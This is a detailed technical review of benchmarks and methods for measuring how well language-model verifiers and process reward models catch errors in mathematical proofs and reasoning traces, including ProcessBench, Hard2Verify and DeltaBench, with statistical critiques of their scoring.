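Neither verifier's ability changes from tier to tier. The reasoning checker catches every wrong answer, so under final-answer labels its acceptance rate falls while its catch rate stays flat, as in *Variation in Verification*. The answer checker accepts every sound solution, so under expert labels it seems to miss more errors while its acceptance rate stays the same. Llama-3.3-70B shows a steeper version of this pattern on ProcessBench.

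Some of the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues counted may therefore have been valid objections to flawed reasoning. In about three fifths of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini did not find that GPT-4o had produced a mistaken solution of its own. Experts would have to read the solutions rejected in those cases to determine how many of the objections were right.

ProcessBench also requires verifiers to identify the exact step where the error occurs, which is harder in the longer solutions of the olympiad tiers. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often verifiers flagged a flawed solution at the wrong step, so we can't tell from the published rates how many failures were of this kind and how many were errors the verifier missed entirely.

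A verifier can catch the same share of wrong answers on hard problems as on easy ones and still be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a verifier might catch 60% of wrong answers on both, but accept 90% of right answers on easy problems and only 60% on hard ones. It would then be six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one on easy problems, but only one and a half times as likely on hard ones. Its catch rate would hold steady only because it was more inclined to reject answers on hard problems.

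Researchers can directly change how readily a verifier rejects steps. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded a verifier's internal activity just before it judged a step. They calculated the average difference in activity between correct rejections and false acceptances, then added that difference to the verifier's activity during later checks. The verifier caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. In one example, Qwen3-8B had accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. After the change, it recalculated and got x + 59. If a benchmark reports only the share of errors caught, a verifier could look more capable when it is only stricter.

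The finding that difficulty doesn't affect the catch rate also has an exception. Zhou and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, and both caught more wrong answers on easier problems in all three subject areas. Many current verifiers reason at length before judging, so this result may apply to them better than the lack of a trend in the other 15 models. Both reasoning models also caught fewer errors made by stronger generators.

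### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks, from grade-school mathematics and Sudoku to factual questions, and found that models were more accurate at checking the tasks they solved more often. Part of this relationship could arise because easier tasks produce more right answers, even if a verifier is no better at judging either right or wrong ones. For example, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and catches 40% of wrong ones gives the correct verdict 90% of the time if nine in ten answers are right, but only 57% of the time if three in ten are.

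Verifier gain, the improvement over the generator's accuracy, avoids this problem. Gains were larger on easier tasks when a different model checked the solutions, but were essentially unrelated to difficulty when models checked their own.

But problems that models solve equally often can still differ greatly in how hard they are to check. Checking accuracy was high relative to solving accuracy on Sudoku, GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and a logic puzzle called 3SAT, and these tasks also had larger gains than the others. A completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, however long it took to solve, because each row, column and box only has to contain every digit once. For many factual questions, checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

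Lu and colleagues also searched the generators' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of solutions by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained little or nothing from checking their own finished solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already done much of the checking while solving. If so, the remaining errors are ones the same model has already missed once.

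### How to separate difficulty from everything else

Comparing GSM8K with Omni-MATH changes at least five things besides the difficulty of the problem.

| What else changes | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of solutions | 264 tokens | 755 tokens | Compare solutions of similar length |
| Generators | 12 models | 8 models, without the less accurate ones | Have the same models solve every problem |
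| Flawed solutions with right answers | 3% | 34% | Score them separately from those with wrong answers |
| Flawed solutions on which the first three experts agreed | 67% | 48% | Keep disputed solutions and settle their labels |
| Open-ended problems | None | About a third | Compare only problems with short answers |

A better design would start with a large pool of problems and measure their pass rates on one set of models. Another set of models would then write solutions to every problem, so that the same attempts don't determine both how hard a problem is and which errors go into the test. Experts would mark the first error and its type, and record whether the final answer is right. Researchers could then estimate

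Log-odds of a catch = a + b × difficulty + c × log(length) + generator + type of error

where the last two terms are adjustments for each generator and type of error. The coefficient b estimates the effect of difficulty among solutions that are alike in the other three respects. A separate model of the same form for sound solutions would show whether difficulty affects acceptance too.

Length and difficulty are so closely related in natural solutions that the estimates could still be imprecise. Planted errors would help, because researchers could put the same kind of error into a short and a long version of each solution. If verifiers missed more errors in the hard problems at both lengths, length couldn't be the reason.

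The verifier should also check each solution twice, once with the correct final answer and once without it. If its scores fell on harder problems only when it didn't have the answer, the likely cause would be that it couldn't solve those problems. If its scores fell even when it had the answer, that would suggest that the reasoning itself was harder to check.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, such a test would need nearly 390 flawed solutions at each level of difficulty. Experts would need more than 900 hours per level to label that many nine-step solutions at the speed Pandit and colleagues report for Hard2Verify.

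## How well do verifiers catch the mistakes of frontier models?

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much stronger than the models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions. The best verifier they tested did well, but many others accepted nearly every step, right or wrong.

### Eighty problems and 200 solutions

The 80 problems come from ten competitions and problem lists that organisers published in or after July 2024. Nearly half are from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and twelve are from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Each generator wrote one proof per problem without web search or code, and divided it into steps. Pandit and colleagues dropped solutions that were garbled or packed into a few dense steps, which left 200 of a possible 240.

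The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution and 63 minutes reviewing it. They had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. If an annotator consulted a model, a verifier based on a similar model might agree with the labels slightly more often.

The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps as right and 780 as wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are right throughout, including four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72. Because there are so few, rejecting one lowers a verifier's acceptance rate for correct solutions by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42, or 85.7%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

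### Most weak verifiers accept nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The table shows nine of them, with the two rates for single steps and the balanced F1 for each of the three tasks.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, whole solution | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
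| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% | 53.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

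Every critic model accepted at least 84% of the right steps, so the models differ mostly in how many wrong steps they caught. GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps and Llama-3.3-70B caught 10%. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a verifier needs some minimum level of that ability. Size matters less. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, caught nearly four times as many wrong steps as Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large.

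Process reward models (PRMs) failed in another way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 78% of the flawed solutions, but it correctly located the first error in only 28% of them and rejected 44% of the correct ones. Skywork-PRM-7B was more likely to flag a correct step (48%) than an incorrect one (26%).

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, a fall of 41 points. The ProcessBench score is an average that includes two easy tiers. Compared with the model's scores on the olympiad tiers, 74.3 and 71.1, the fall is 34 to 37 points. The 37.3 seems to come from half of Hard2Verify, because Pandit and colleagues used 100 solutions to choose thresholds for the PRMs, and this model's percentages fit a set of 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions. The model accepted ten of the 18 sound solutions. With so few, its true acceptance rate could be as low as 34% or as high as 75%, but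 that would only move its balanced F1 to about 31 or 41, so the fall is real. A threshold chosen for the first-error task alone might have made it smaller. The fall has several possible causes, because Hard2Verify uses stronger models to generate solutions and has longer steps, more proofs and stricter labels than ProcessBench.

Pandit and colleagues use 50% as the score for random guessing. That is far too high for balanced F1 on the first-error task, but it suits balanced accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has a balanced accuracy of 41.8%, which is worse than accepting every solution. It locates some errors but also rejects many sound solutions.

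### Errors that a verifier missed

One of the missed errors is in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. The solution shows that two expressions are equal at one point, then treats them as the same polynomial and matches their coefficients. But different polynomials can be equal at a point. For example, x² + 1 and 2x both equal 2 when x = 1, but their coefficients differ. Two polynomials of degree at most d are guaranteed to be identical only if they agree at more than d points.

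The annotators marked the step as wrong for this reason. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it and didn't mention the jump from one point to all of them. It also accepted a proof by cases from Claude Sonnet 4 that left out a case. In both solutions, the verifier had to notice a missing argument, which rereading the calculations would not reveal. Pandit and colleagues say they saw this pattern repeatedly in Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts, but they don't give a count.

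Some errors in frontier models' proofs are much easier to test. Wang and colleagues print one that a verifier caught in another Hard2Verify solution. The solution claims that every root of

rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the left side factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. A verifier can find this error by trying the smallest case.

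### Which models' mistakes are hardest to catch?

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each generated solutions and served as verifiers. All three verifiers caught the largest share of wrong steps in Claude's solutions. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain much of this, because the three models worked on the same problems, though Pandit and colleagues dropped some of the solutions. The result agrees with *Variation in Verification*, which found that weaker generators make more obvious mistakes.

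But the strongest generator's mistakes were not the hardest to catch. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini, yet both models caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's work. The step-by-step scores might exaggerate such differences. A wrong step usually makes later steps wrong, so a verifier can gain or lose credit for five or six steps depending on whether it catches one early error. A few solutions with many wrong steps can therefore greatly change the share of wrong steps caught in a generator's work.

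Gemini and GPT-5 both had their lowest catch rates on Gemini's solutions, so the mistakes in those solutions must be at least partly to blame for being hard to see. Gemini's low rate on its own solutions could also be a sign that models overlook their own mistakes. The evidence for such a bias is somewhat clearer for correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also favoured its own correct steps, but by less. Claude accepted nearly all correct steps, whichever model had written them.

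Pandit and colleagues also ask whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model got right with the share of its own steps that it later judged accurately. The second share was higher on nearly all problems. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers can be weaker than the generators they check.

However, this comparison shows only that the models did better than a verifier that accepts every step, which is a low bar. Such a verifier is correct only on the right steps, so its accuracy equals the share of steps that are right. Suppose a model gets 55% of its steps right and, as a verifier, accepts 97.5% of right steps and catches 43.7% of wrong ones, Claude's overall rates. It would judge 73% of the steps correctly, well above 55%, while missing more than half of the errors.

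### Longer thinking and repeated checks

Pandit and colleagues tested two ways to give a verifier more computing power, letting it reason for longer and running it several times. Increasing the reasoning effort from low to high raised gpt-oss-120b's balanced F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20b's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 gained about nine points.

The researchers had gpt-oss-20b check each solution 4 to 16 times at low effort and took a majority vote on each step, but this hardly changed the score. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so one careful reading helps more than several quick ones.

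The voting rule is another possible explanation. Suppose a verifier flags a certain wrong step in 40% of runs and a certain right step in 6%, and the runs are independent. The chance that three runs together flag a step depends on the rule for combining their results.

| Rule | Wrong step flagged | Right step flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 6% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 1% |
| Any of three | 78% | 17% |

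A majority vote across several runs strengthens whichever verdict is already more common. A verifier that misses most errors usually accepts a flawed step, so voting makes it slightly more lenient. Rejecting every step that at least one run flags makes the verifier stricter.

Wang and colleagues tested both rules on three runs of gpt-oss-120b. They also tested a third method, deliberation, in which each copy of the model lists the flaws it finds, with step numbers, and the copies then take turns arguing about them. Another copy moderates, choosing which copy speaks next and tracking points of agreement. It sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution. Its final list includes flaws that most copies supported and flaws that one copy raised and no other copy disputed. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published scores.

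| Method | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy (average of three) | 53.7% | 93.3% | 68.2 |
| Majority vote | 52.4% | 94.4% | 67.4 |
| Any copy flags the step | 74.1% | 87.3% | 80.2 |
| Deliberation | 78.6% | 86.4% | 82.3 |

Counting every flag, without deliberation, achieved twelve of the fourteen points that deliberation gained. With three copies of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, counting every flag scored one point higher than deliberation. Wang and colleagues accept that pooling independent judgements provides most of the gain, and that deliberation mainly removes duplicates and resolves contradictions.

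The copies also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, about 90% of the wrong steps would have been flagged by at least one of the three, but only 74% were. More runs can still catch more errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini check each Hard2Verify solution eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5 caught in a single run, but each extra run also added false alarms.

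Having the model rewrite each proof before checking it reduced the false alarms. The rewritten proof consists of self-contained blocks, each with its assumptions, conclusion and the argument between them, and the model checks each block separately. Over eight runs, this method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than direct checking and caught about as many errors.

In one olympiad solution, for example, an early result is that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The two statements are far apart in the original proof. The rewritten version lists the early result among the lemma's assumptions, and there the model caught the error.

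### Scores from 2026

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al., August 2026) also gives scores for newer models, each checking alone. The acceptance rates are again calculated from the published figures.

| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | Balanced F1, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 85.0% | 83.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 89.9% | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 89.0% | 71.2 ± 3.4 |
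| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 90.3% | 69.5 ± 3.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 55.5% | 92.5% | 69.4 ± 4.4 |

Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by rescoring the verifiers on 10,000 random samples of 200 solutions, drawn from the benchmark with repeats allowed. They sampled whole solutions rather than individual steps because a verifier's verdicts on the steps of one solution tend to be right or wrong together. GPT-5.4 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.6, but the four models below it are too close to rank. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many solutions, or some 2,000 hours of annotation.

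Pandit and colleagues prompted models to give a verdict on every step. For all these scores, Wang and colleagues instead prompted them to list flaws, and counted any step not on the list as accepted. The model also had to rate how specific each criticism was, from 1 to 5, and leave out any rated below 4. The new prompt made little difference for GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original prompt and 83.9 with this one. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison for the other models.

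The prompt may matter much more for some verifiers. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the old prompt, in the tests by Pandit and colleagues, but between 65.4 and 69.3 in four runs with the new one. The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 62% to between 50% and 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points lower with the new prompt than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did with the old one. It seems unlikely that the newer model is so much worse at finding errors. The new prompt demands specific criticism, which could easily make a model leave out errors it only suspects.

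The choice of prompt affects the most striking result in *Reasoning Jury*, that three copies of an open model beat Opus 4.6 by almost nine points. Checking all 200 solutions cost about $12 with the three copies and $79 with Opus, but Opus might have scored higher with a prompt that asked about every step. The gain from deliberation also falls from fourteen points to eight when the baseline is a single copy of gpt-oss-120b with the old prompt, which scored 74.6. The three copies would probably score higher with the old prompt too, so a fair test would use the same prompt for every method.

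### Have the scores reached the limit of the labels?

With the original prompt, GPT-5 scored 85.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3. The later model may be no better at checking proofs, or it may be better by a few points, a difference too small to detect with a sample of 200 solutions. The labels may also contain enough mistakes and debatable decisions to limit both models' scores.

GPT-5's errors provide some indirect evidence. It missed about 166 of the 780 wrong steps but accepted only ten of the 158 flawed solutions. A flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average, so those ten would account for roughly 50 of the missed steps. The other 116 or so are in solutions that GPT-5 rejected, where its judgments matched the annotators' on whether the solution contained an error but differed on which steps were wrong.

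Some of these will be real misses, since GPT-5 could reject a solution for one error and overlook another. Others may be disagreements between annotators and verifiers about whether a step builds on an earlier mistake. Both had the same rule for steps that do, but careful readers can differ on which steps those are. Making a verifier better at mathematics wouldn't remove such disagreements.

GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same as GPT-5 but flagged more steps as wrong, at least with the prompt that Wang and colleagues wrote. It caught 83% of the wrong steps, compared with GPT-5's 79%, but accepted only 85% of the right ones, compared with 94%. It therefore flagged about 160 steps that the annotators had passed. GPT-5.4 may simply be stricter, or it may have found errors that the annotators missed. If half of the 160 steps are in fact wrong, then with corrected labels GPT-5.4 would catch 84% of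 the wrong steps and accept 92% of the right ones, and its balanced F1 would rise from 84 to 88.

Experts could settle this by rereading the 160 steps without knowing which verdict came from the annotators and which from the model. At the original pace of 16 minutes per step, that would take about 43 hours. They should also reread some undisputed steps to find errors that both the annotators and the model missed.

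Results from panels of verifiers don't settle whether the labels limit scores. A panel of five models that included GPT-5.4 scored 84.4 after deliberation, and smaller versions of the panel scored between 84.5 and 84.7. The scores may have stopped rising because the labels limit them, or because the panel mostly followed its strongest member, which is how Wang and colleagues explain it. Without GPT-5.4, the other four models reached 81.7, although the best of them scored only 73.7 alone.

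The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that verifiers stopped improving between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The proprietary models in this comparison came out in February and March 2026, and later ones may score differently.

### How strictness changes the score

Several of these differences come from how readily a verifier rejects a step. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026), Zhou and colleagues adjusted this tendency by changing the verifier's internal activity. The change worked best at the paragraph break just before the verifier starts writing about a step, in a layer just past the middle of the network. They take this to mean that the verifier is already inclined to accept or reject the step before it writes its reasons.

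On the MATH tier of ProcessBench, the strongest push towards rejection cut by a third the number of flawed solutions that Qwen3-8B passed as error-free, and the strongest push towards acceptance cut by 57% the number of sound solutions it rejected. But when applied to every solution, each push improved one rate and worsened the other.

The researchers then made the push depend on the solution. A small classifier estimates whether the solution is sound, based on the verifier's internal activity after it has read the problem and solution. The method makes the verifier stricter if the solution is probably flawed and more lenient if it is probably sound. The table gives results for naming the first error on Hard2Verify. FARE-20B is gpt-oss-20b with further training for evaluation tasks. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

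| Verifier | Method | Localisation rate | Acceptance rate | Balanced F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 22.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | More critical prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt, vote over eight runs | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt, adaptive push | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 | 48.9 |
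| FARE-20B | Its own prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| FARE-20B | Its own prompt, adaptive push | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 | 59.2 |

With the critical prompt, Qwen3-8B located 5 more errors per hundred flawed solutions but also rejected 15 more of every hundred sound ones. Its balanced F1 rose by seven points, while its balanced accuracy fell by five. The adaptive push is the best method for this model by balanced F1, but the vote is best by balanced accuracy. The vote brought the acceptance rate for sound solutions most of the way back up but located hardly any more errors.

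They disagree because balanced F1 gives more weight to whichever rate is lower. With A for the acceptance rate and L for the localisation rate, a small gain in L raises the score by (A/L)² times as much as an equally small gain in A. For Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt, that ratio is

(94.0 / 12.8)² ≈ 54

so the verifier could give up many points of acceptance for one point of localisation and still come out ahead. For GPT-5 on the same task, the ratio is only 1.6. A weak verifier can therefore raise its balanced F1 on Hard2Verify considerably just by rejecting more, while a strong one has much less to gain.

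FARE-20B improved differently, because the adaptive push raised both its acceptance and localisation rates. The classifier must have supplied information the verifier had not been using about which solutions were flawed. The gain in acceptance is only about two solutions out of 42, so the gain in localisation is more convincing.

ProcessBench rewards strictness alone less, at least for a verifier that already locates a fair share of the errors. On its OlympiadBench tier, Qwen3-8B with the critical prompt located 58.4% of the errors and accepted 77.9% of the sound solutions. To raise its balanced F1 from there, it would have to gain more than half a point of localisation for each point of acceptance it gave up. When Zhou and colleagues pushed Qwen3-8B towards rejection on every solution, it located about as many errors across the four tiers as with a selective push, but its balanced F1 was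 lower because it rejected many more sound solutions.

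## What happens with very long reasoning and research-level proofs?

The solutions in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are finished write-ups, which present every step as true. Before a reasoning model answers, it produces a messier text called a reasoning trace, in which it tries an approach, makes a mistake, notices it and tries again. A verifier reading the trace has to work out whether each step is right and whether the model still relies on it. Research papers are also long, but their proofs have no final answer that could reveal a mistake.

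### When a model corrects itself

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 reasoning traces into graphs that show which earlier steps each step builds on, checks or contradicts. The traces come from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, working on competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. In one trace, a model calculates the mass of an ethoxy group (OCH₂CH₃) as 16 + 13 = 31. It then writes "Wait", corrects this to 16 + 29 = 45 and continues with the new value.

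Models made an average of 19.1 local checks like this per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a whole solution. Some local checks led a model to explicitly contradict an earlier step. A language model judge rated 64% of the original steps as correct, and 84% of their replacements. Corrections therefore tend to help, but models also retract many correct steps, so a benchmark can't assume that every retracted step was an error.

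Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the errors in the reasoning models' traces played no part in deriving the answer, 6.0% were used to derive an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The first figure may be too high, because language models identified the links between steps. On traces that people had labelled, the best model's links had an F1 of only 0.65. If a model missed the link between an error and the answer, the error would appear to be unused.

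### Does a repaired mistake count as an error?

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that whether a step is correct depends only on the step and what came before it. A wrong step is therefore still wrong even if the model corrects it later.

Labelling PRM training data by having a model continue from each step breaks this rule, because a step can count as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Suppose the model repairs a certain mistake in 20% of its continuations. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one reaches the right answer is

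1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

so the wrong step will usually get a "correct" label. The better a model is at correcting itself, the worse this problem becomes.

Xie and colleagues used a language model to check each successful continuation and discard it as evidence if a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If the model detected 90% of the corrections in the example above, the chance of a wrong label would fall from 83% to 15%. On human-labelled steps from PRM800K, this filter raised the labels' F1 by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. But only 67% to 69% of the filtered labels matched the human ones.

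Filtering the labels also improved the PRMs trained on them. A PRM with 7 billion parameters averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench when trained on the original labels and 44.3 when trained on the filtered ones. Its score rose to 57.4 after further rounds of training, in which the PRM's scores replaced labels that differed greatly from them.

Wang and colleagues also count repaired mistakes, but their panel of models can rate them as minor. In one trace, the model wrote that a set with a certain property can't contain consecutive integers. One step later, it correctly wrote that the set can't contain three consecutive integers. The panel flagged the first statement as a minor defect.

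A model may also state something false deliberately, as in a proof by contradiction, where it assumes a false statement in order to refute it. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of this pattern, and 2,514 in which a model worked through alternatives by assuming one at a time. They argue that evaluators should treat the false steps that follow from such assumptions differently from ordinary errors.

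The best solution is to give each step two labels, one for whether it is wrong and one for whether the final argument relies on it. A repaired mistake counts as an error under the first label if the model had asserted it as true, but it doesn't make the whole argument flawed if nothing in the final derivation depends on it. In the ethoxy example, the first sum is wrong but the reasoning that leads to the answer is unaffected. A benchmark that records only the first error would class the trace as flawed and penalise a verifier for accepting it.

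Traces also contain clues that finished solutions lack. In the mathematics and science traces, 78% of the steps with favourable comments from the reasoning models were correct, compared with 66% of those with unsure comments and 46% of those with critical ones. A verifier could therefore find some errors just by looking for doubtful or critical comments.

### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 labelled traces generated by three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Nearly half the traces are about mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens, more than twice as many as the average Hard2Verify solution.

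Labelling every step of such long texts would take too much work, and many steps contribute little, so He and colleagues divided each trace into sections. They split the trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces so that each section covered one subtask. A trace has 16 sections on average. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded whether each section contained an error and whether it helped to reach the right answer. They also noted where the model changed strategy or reflected on its work. On average, 27% of the reasoning was redundant, and about two thirds of the reflections were useless.

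A verifier has to list all the bad sections in a trace, and its list gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a trace has two bad sections and the verifier flags three sections, one of them correctly, its precision is a third, its recall is a half and its F1 is 40%. The benchmark's main score, macro-F1, is the average of these scores over all traces, so a trace with one bad section counts as much as a trace with ten.

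That is close to the best score in the original tests, GPT-4-turbo's 40.8%. Reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4% and o1-preview scored 27.0%. The difference was mainly in recall. GPT-4-turbo found 57% of the bad sections and o1-preview found 28%, while their precision was closer, at 37% and 31%. The best PRM scored 29.2%.

The score covers sections with errors, according to He and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues found that the published scoring program also counts useless sections as bad. A verifier therefore loses credit for accepting a true but useless section, as it would for accepting a redundant step in *PRMBench*.

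Critic models scored lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The scores of PRMs, which score one section at a time, varied less with length but were lower overall. Harder problems may produce longer traces, so length might not be the only cause of the critics' drop. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. It may overlook its own mistakes, or its mistakes may be harder for any verifier to find.

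### DeltaBench scores in 2026

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for newer models on 1,226 of the traces, leaving out ten that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't process. The table gives scores under DeltaBench's own rules and then for all sections pooled. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Precision, averaged over traces | Recall, averaged over traces | Pooled precision | Pooled recall | Pooled acceptance rate |
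|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of gpt-oss-120b (average of three) | 39.1% | 40.1% | 45.5% | 19.9% | 42.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.4% | 42.8% | 54.1% | 17.3% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 42.9% | 65.6% | 17.1% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, with deliberation | 47.9% | 43.7% | 65.7% | 16.8% | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, counting every flag | 48.2% | 44.8% | 64.1% | 17.2% | 61.5% | 61.9% |

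The panel of open models did about as well as GPT-5.4, but deliberation was not the reason, because simply counting every flag from the three copies gave a slightly higher score.

Pooled precision is low partly because bad sections are rare. The published scores imply that about 11% of the pooled sections count as bad. Out of 1,000 sections, GPT-5.4 would correctly flag 71 of the 114 bad ones and wrongly flag 345 of the 886 good ones, so 17% of its flags would be right, compared with 11% if it flagged sections at random. To reach 50% precision while finding the same number of bad sections, GPT-5.4 would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 39% to 8%.

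Precision is so much higher in the DeltaBench columns because of the scoring rules. DeltaBench ignores any flag after the last annotated section. This cut-off raises GPT-5.4's pooled F1 from 26.9% to 46.2%, so averaging over traces can't be the main reason for the difference. If the cut-off removes only false alarms, nearly two thirds of GPT-5.4's false alarms come after the last annotated section.

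Some of these late flags may be valid. He et al. found that 27% of the reasoning was redundant, before counting sections with errors, but only 11% of the pooled sections count as bad. The pooled measure may therefore treat many sections as good only because nobody labelled them.

DeltaBench's own score has the opposite weakness, because it is generous to verifiers that flag a lot. If 27% of a trace's sections are bad, a program that flags every section gets an F1 of

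2 × 0.27 / 1.27 ≈ 43%

This is about what Opus 4.6 scored. Neither paper includes such a program in its main results, so part of the rise from 40.8% to 48% could come from flagging more sections rather than from better checking.

### Testing a verifier by letting the model try again

Wang and colleagues also tested a panel without using labelled sections. Nemotron-3-super, an open reasoning model, wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 1,920 traces averaged about 13,000 tokens, three times the DeltaBench average. Four other open models checked the traces.

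The panel reported an actual defect in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers (97%), but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%). Some of those 505 may contain real mistakes that didn't affect the answer, such as the errors Lee and colleagues found that were later repaired or never used.

Nemotron then solved each of the 877 flagged problems again. Its accuracy on them rose from 57.6% to 71.2% when it saw only which steps the panel had flagged, and to 76.2% when it also saw the explanations and severity ratings. The explanations sometimes included a corrected value, which may account for part of the extra five points. Some of the initial rise could also come from having a second attempt, because no test had the model try again without feedback.

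### Grading olympiad proofs

In April 2025, models were very poor at judging proofs, and they were also poor at writing them. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, gave five models 455 problems from IMO shortlists. Seven human evaluators found that at most 3.8% of any model's solutions were fully correct. DeepSeek-R1 got the final answer right on 63.2% of the problems that had one, but none of those solutions was fully correct.

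Mahdavi and colleagues then used the same models as verifiers. They took correct solutions from an online problem-solving forum and paired them with wrong model-written solutions that contained obvious fallacies, such as generalizing from a few examples. The models first judged each solution separately, then saw both and had to choose the correct one.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct choice from a pair |
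|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |

The three OpenAI models accepted wrong solutions more often than correct ones. However, people wrote all the correct solutions and models wrote all the wrong ones. Forum solutions often skip steps that their readers can fill in, so a verifier might reject them. It might also favour writing that resembles its own. A fairer test would have included correct solutions by models, but the models had produced hardly any.

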